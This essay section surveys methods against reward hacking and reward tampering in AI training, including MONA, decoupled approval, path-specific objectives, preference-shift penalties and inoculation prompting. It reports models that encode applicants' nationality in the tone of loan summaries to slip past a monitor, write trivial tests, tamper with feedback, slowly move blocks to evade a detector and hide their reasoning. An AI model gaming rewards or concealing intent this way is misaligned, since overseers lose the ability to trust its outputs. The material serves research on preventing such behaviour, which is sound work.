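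In one test, a language model first rewrites an invented loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor deducts points for any hint of it. The model then accepts or rejects the loan after seeing only the rewritten version. To give the model an incentive to leak the nationality, the researchers labelled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses, flipped 30% of the labels at random, and then made every "accept" applicant Welsh and every "reject" applicant English. A model that judges only the finances can match the label about 70% of the time, while one that knows the nationality can always match it.

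With ordinary RL, the model learned to cheat by conveying applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. Its decisions were more accurate than was possible from the applicants' finances alone, yet the monitor deducted less than 0.002 points out of 1. The model described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned that an English applicant with the same figures had very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's performance fell sharply.

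The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the swap made no difference. Both methods used the same rewards. In ordinary RL, the reward for a correct decision also reinforces the summary that led to it, so slanted summaries become more common. MONA reinforces the summary only with the monitor's score, which is the same for slanted and neutral summaries if the monitor misses the slant.

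In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they were thorough. Ordinary RL taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests. But MONA cannot prevent cheats that take a single step, so the model could still learn to write code that just stores the expected outputs.

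MONA's main drawback is that an agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. Partly for this reason, the researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems. They designed it for future agents whose strategies people cannot evaluate.

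### When the overseer can be swayed

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the approval it receives for the current step. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the loan task in which this was easy. A frozen model read each summary and decided on the loan, and the outcome of that decision served as the approval in place of an overseer's judgement. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, because the slant led the frozen model to the right answer.

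Approval must therefore depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. This makes relying on a better forecaster risky. Traders in a prediction market, for instance, might notice the coded nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. At the extreme, an overseer who bases approval on the final result has recreated ordinary RL.

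*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied approval from an imperfect, learned overseer. In its small gridworld task, the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. In the data released with the original study, agents trained with ordinary RL used this hack in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

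Heath replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended or to hacking behaviour. The best run had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that seldom gets even one box into the hole has little chance to discover the double score, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

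MONA also gives no guarantee about the policy it produces. A language model may already have goals from earlier training and pursue them over many steps, even though MONA does not reward it for doing so. Lengthening the horizon slightly can also have unpredictable effects. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Developers could also undo the myopia by training several agents with MONA and keeping the one with the highest total reward, because that selection would itself optimise for reward over many steps.

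### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider agents that can corrupt the approval they are trained on. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

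Suppose an agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at that step. If the agent always asks about the action it carries out, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training favours tampering. If it draws the two actions separately, it receives these ratings:

| Action carried out | Rating when it asks about working | Rating when it asks about tampering |
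|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

An agent that tampers half the time receives an average rating of 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Tampering has raised both averages by 5, so working keeps its true lead of 1. If the agent tampers with probability p, both averages rise by 10p. Raising the probability of one action lowers the others, so a bonus that all actions share has no effect on the policy on average. In symbols, let k be the action the agent asks about, π(k) its probability, and c the amount that tampering adds. The contribution of c to the average update is

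E[c ∇log π(k)] = E[c] × E[∇log π(k)] = 0.

The first step holds because the agent draws k independently of the action that determines c. The second holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. The bonus cancels only on average, so individual updates can still push the policy towards tampering.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

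| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with feedback that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row is a baseline that shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by doing so. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval of single steps, and decoupling removed the remaining excess over the baseline. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%, which was still above the baseline.

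These agents had an unusually good supervisor, a neural network that had learned the task from uncorrupted rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never carried out, without seeing their results. Training also took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

The cancellation fails for what Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own ratings. Suppose tampering in the example adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, working then has an average rating of 1 and tampering has an average rating of 10p, so training favours tampering once p exceeds 10%. An assistant that persuades its user to approve of persuasion could have this effect. The researchers suspect that decoupling may still work when such actions are rare, but they have not proved it.

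### Credit that bypasses a delicate variable

MONA withholds credit for everything that happens after the current step. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which withhold credit only for effects that pass through a "delicate" variable. Such a variable is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, like a user's political opinions. For each action, the agent calculates the reward that would follow if the delicate variable developed as it would have after some default action. It then chooses the action with the highest calculated reward.

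In the simplest test, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. With the person's position as the delicate variable, the agent evaluates the short way as though the person were still there, so it goes the long way and earns 1. If it pushes the person in by accident, however, it then takes the short way. The objective removes the agent's incentive to push the person, but gives it no incentive to avoid doing so by accident.

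For effects that last more than one step, no experiment can measure the path-specific reward without further assumptions. Suppose a recommendation makes a user stay longer on a site. The longer visit brings more clicks, which should count. It also exposes the user to more posts that change their opinions, and clicks caused by those changes should not count. Separating the two effects would require a user who stays longer but has the opinions they would have formed on a shorter visit. A simulation can construct this combination, but an experiment can't, because it can't observe the same user making both the longer and the shorter visit.

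Designers must therefore estimate how the delicate variable would have developed. They can simulate it under a trusted default policy, assume a rule for its natural drift, or hold it at its current value. In Farquhar and colleagues' version of Krueger's recommender, all three worked about equally well and added less than 15% to the training time. This was possible because the simulation had an exact record of every user's interests. Several earlier proposals, including counterfactual reward functions and context swapping, are particular ways of making this estimate. All of them also require someone to decide which variables are delicate, which is partly a moral question.

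### Penalties for shifting preferences

A path-specific objective leaves a recommender's effect on its users' preferences out of the score, whereas a penalty lowers the score for unwanted changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model to infer each user's changing preferences from a site's records of what it showed its users and what they chose. The model can then simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone releases it.

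Carroll and colleagues gave the penalised recommender a reward with three equally weighted parts. The first is ordinary engagement. The other two measure how much the items a user chooses would have appealed to that user with their initial preferences, and with the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the site had recommended items at random. The researchers tested the method on simulated users who were more predictable, and so more profitable, when they had certain preferences.

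| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised RL recommender drove its users towards one narrow set of preferences. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, a larger drop than the "slight" one the researchers describe. The sum of the three scores rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Training maximised that sum, so the increase shows that the optimisation worked, but not that users would be better off.

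These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to train on its learned model of users instead, and the penalty worked almost as well that way, with a total of 15.52. But the learned model scored manipulation too highly. It estimated a total of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender trained on it, when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a developer could use such a model to compare recommenders but should not rely on it to decide whether one is safe.

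Neither baseline is neutral. Scoring by users' initial preferences can lock users into them. Random recommendations leave room for change, but they also affect people, as the TipTop trial showed. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences people would develop if they could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect such data, so random recommendations are a substitute. They accept that the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes.

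### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed reward but changes the instructions. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out after release. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on code that passed the given tests but failed on other inputs, using prompts that asked for such code. The model can then produce this code by following instructions, so training has less effect on its behaviour when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

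Across four settings, models trained with the method learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without a large loss in the skills they were meant to learn. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training worked better, so developers can compare candidate prompts without a training run for each. They still need to know which behaviour to ask for, so the method is of limited use against hacks that nobody has noticed.

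Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, applied the method to models trained on insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example reduced this misbehaviour in standard tests.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the misbehaviour can return in other contexts. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same instruction and then tested it with various system prompts. The model showed misalignment under some harmless prompts, which is stronger evidence of a problem than misbehaviour under the original instruction, where the model is told to be malicious. A developer who tested it only in the standard way could therefore wrongly conclude that inoculation had worked. Højmark and colleagues likewise consider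 inoculation a partial remedy. It narrows the gap between instructed behaviour and rewarded behaviour, but the model may still generalise badly.

### Penalising visible reasoning about graders

Penalising a model for writing that it intends to please its grader may only teach it to hide such thoughts. Suppose, using the accuracies from the loan task, that an honest model earns 0.7 and a cheating one earns 1. If a monitor deducts 0.5 for visible reasoning about cheating, a model that cheats openly earns 0.5. A model that cheats without writing about it still earns 1, so cheating silently is still the best strategy.

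The experiment with the tampering detector shows that this can happen with actions. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Models can also hide their reasoning without any such pressure. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded summaries for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality only through tone. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before RL began. A lack of suspicious reasoning therefore does not show that a model is honest, even if nobody has penalised such reasoning.

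OpenAI gives the same warning about training against probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity. Its researchers are instead using the reasoning models still write down to check whether new detection methods work. This would help settle cases such as o3's log reports, where misbehaviour and visible reasoning about oversight almost disappeared together.

Højmark and colleagues also warn that punishing a reward-seeking model for misbehaviour may teach it only that graders punish that behaviour in that setting. They cite earlier alignment training that generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

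### Applying the remedies to one recommender

The first fix in the table, which is similar to the one for Composer, would prevent the hypothetical recommender from raising its accuracy from 75% to 87% the way it did, but none of the methods above would.

| Remedy | What it removes | Effect on the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Count departed users as wrong predictions | The route | Losing them lowers its score to 48% |
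| MONA | Credit for later effects | It gains nothing from later departures, but an overseer could still approve recommendations that bore people |
| Decoupled approval | Credit from corrupted ratings | Decoupling does not help, because a departure does not corrupt any rating |
| Path-specific objective | Credit for changing the audience | Its score stays at 75%, so it has no reason to lose users or to keep them |
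| Penalty for departures | The net gain from using the route, if the penalty is large enough | It depends on how many departures the designers consider natural |
| Inoculation prompting | Generalisation from using the route | It still loses users during training |

The first remedy is the simplest, but designers must know about the route and keep a record of everyone who left. The path-specific objective also needs such a record. Minimax regret would change the training cases instead, but it would need hard-to-predict users to train on.

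Inoculation prompting is a poor fit for any system that learns from real users, because it permits the unwanted behaviour during training. If Composer's prompt had allowed broken tool calls, Cursor's customers would have received more of them.
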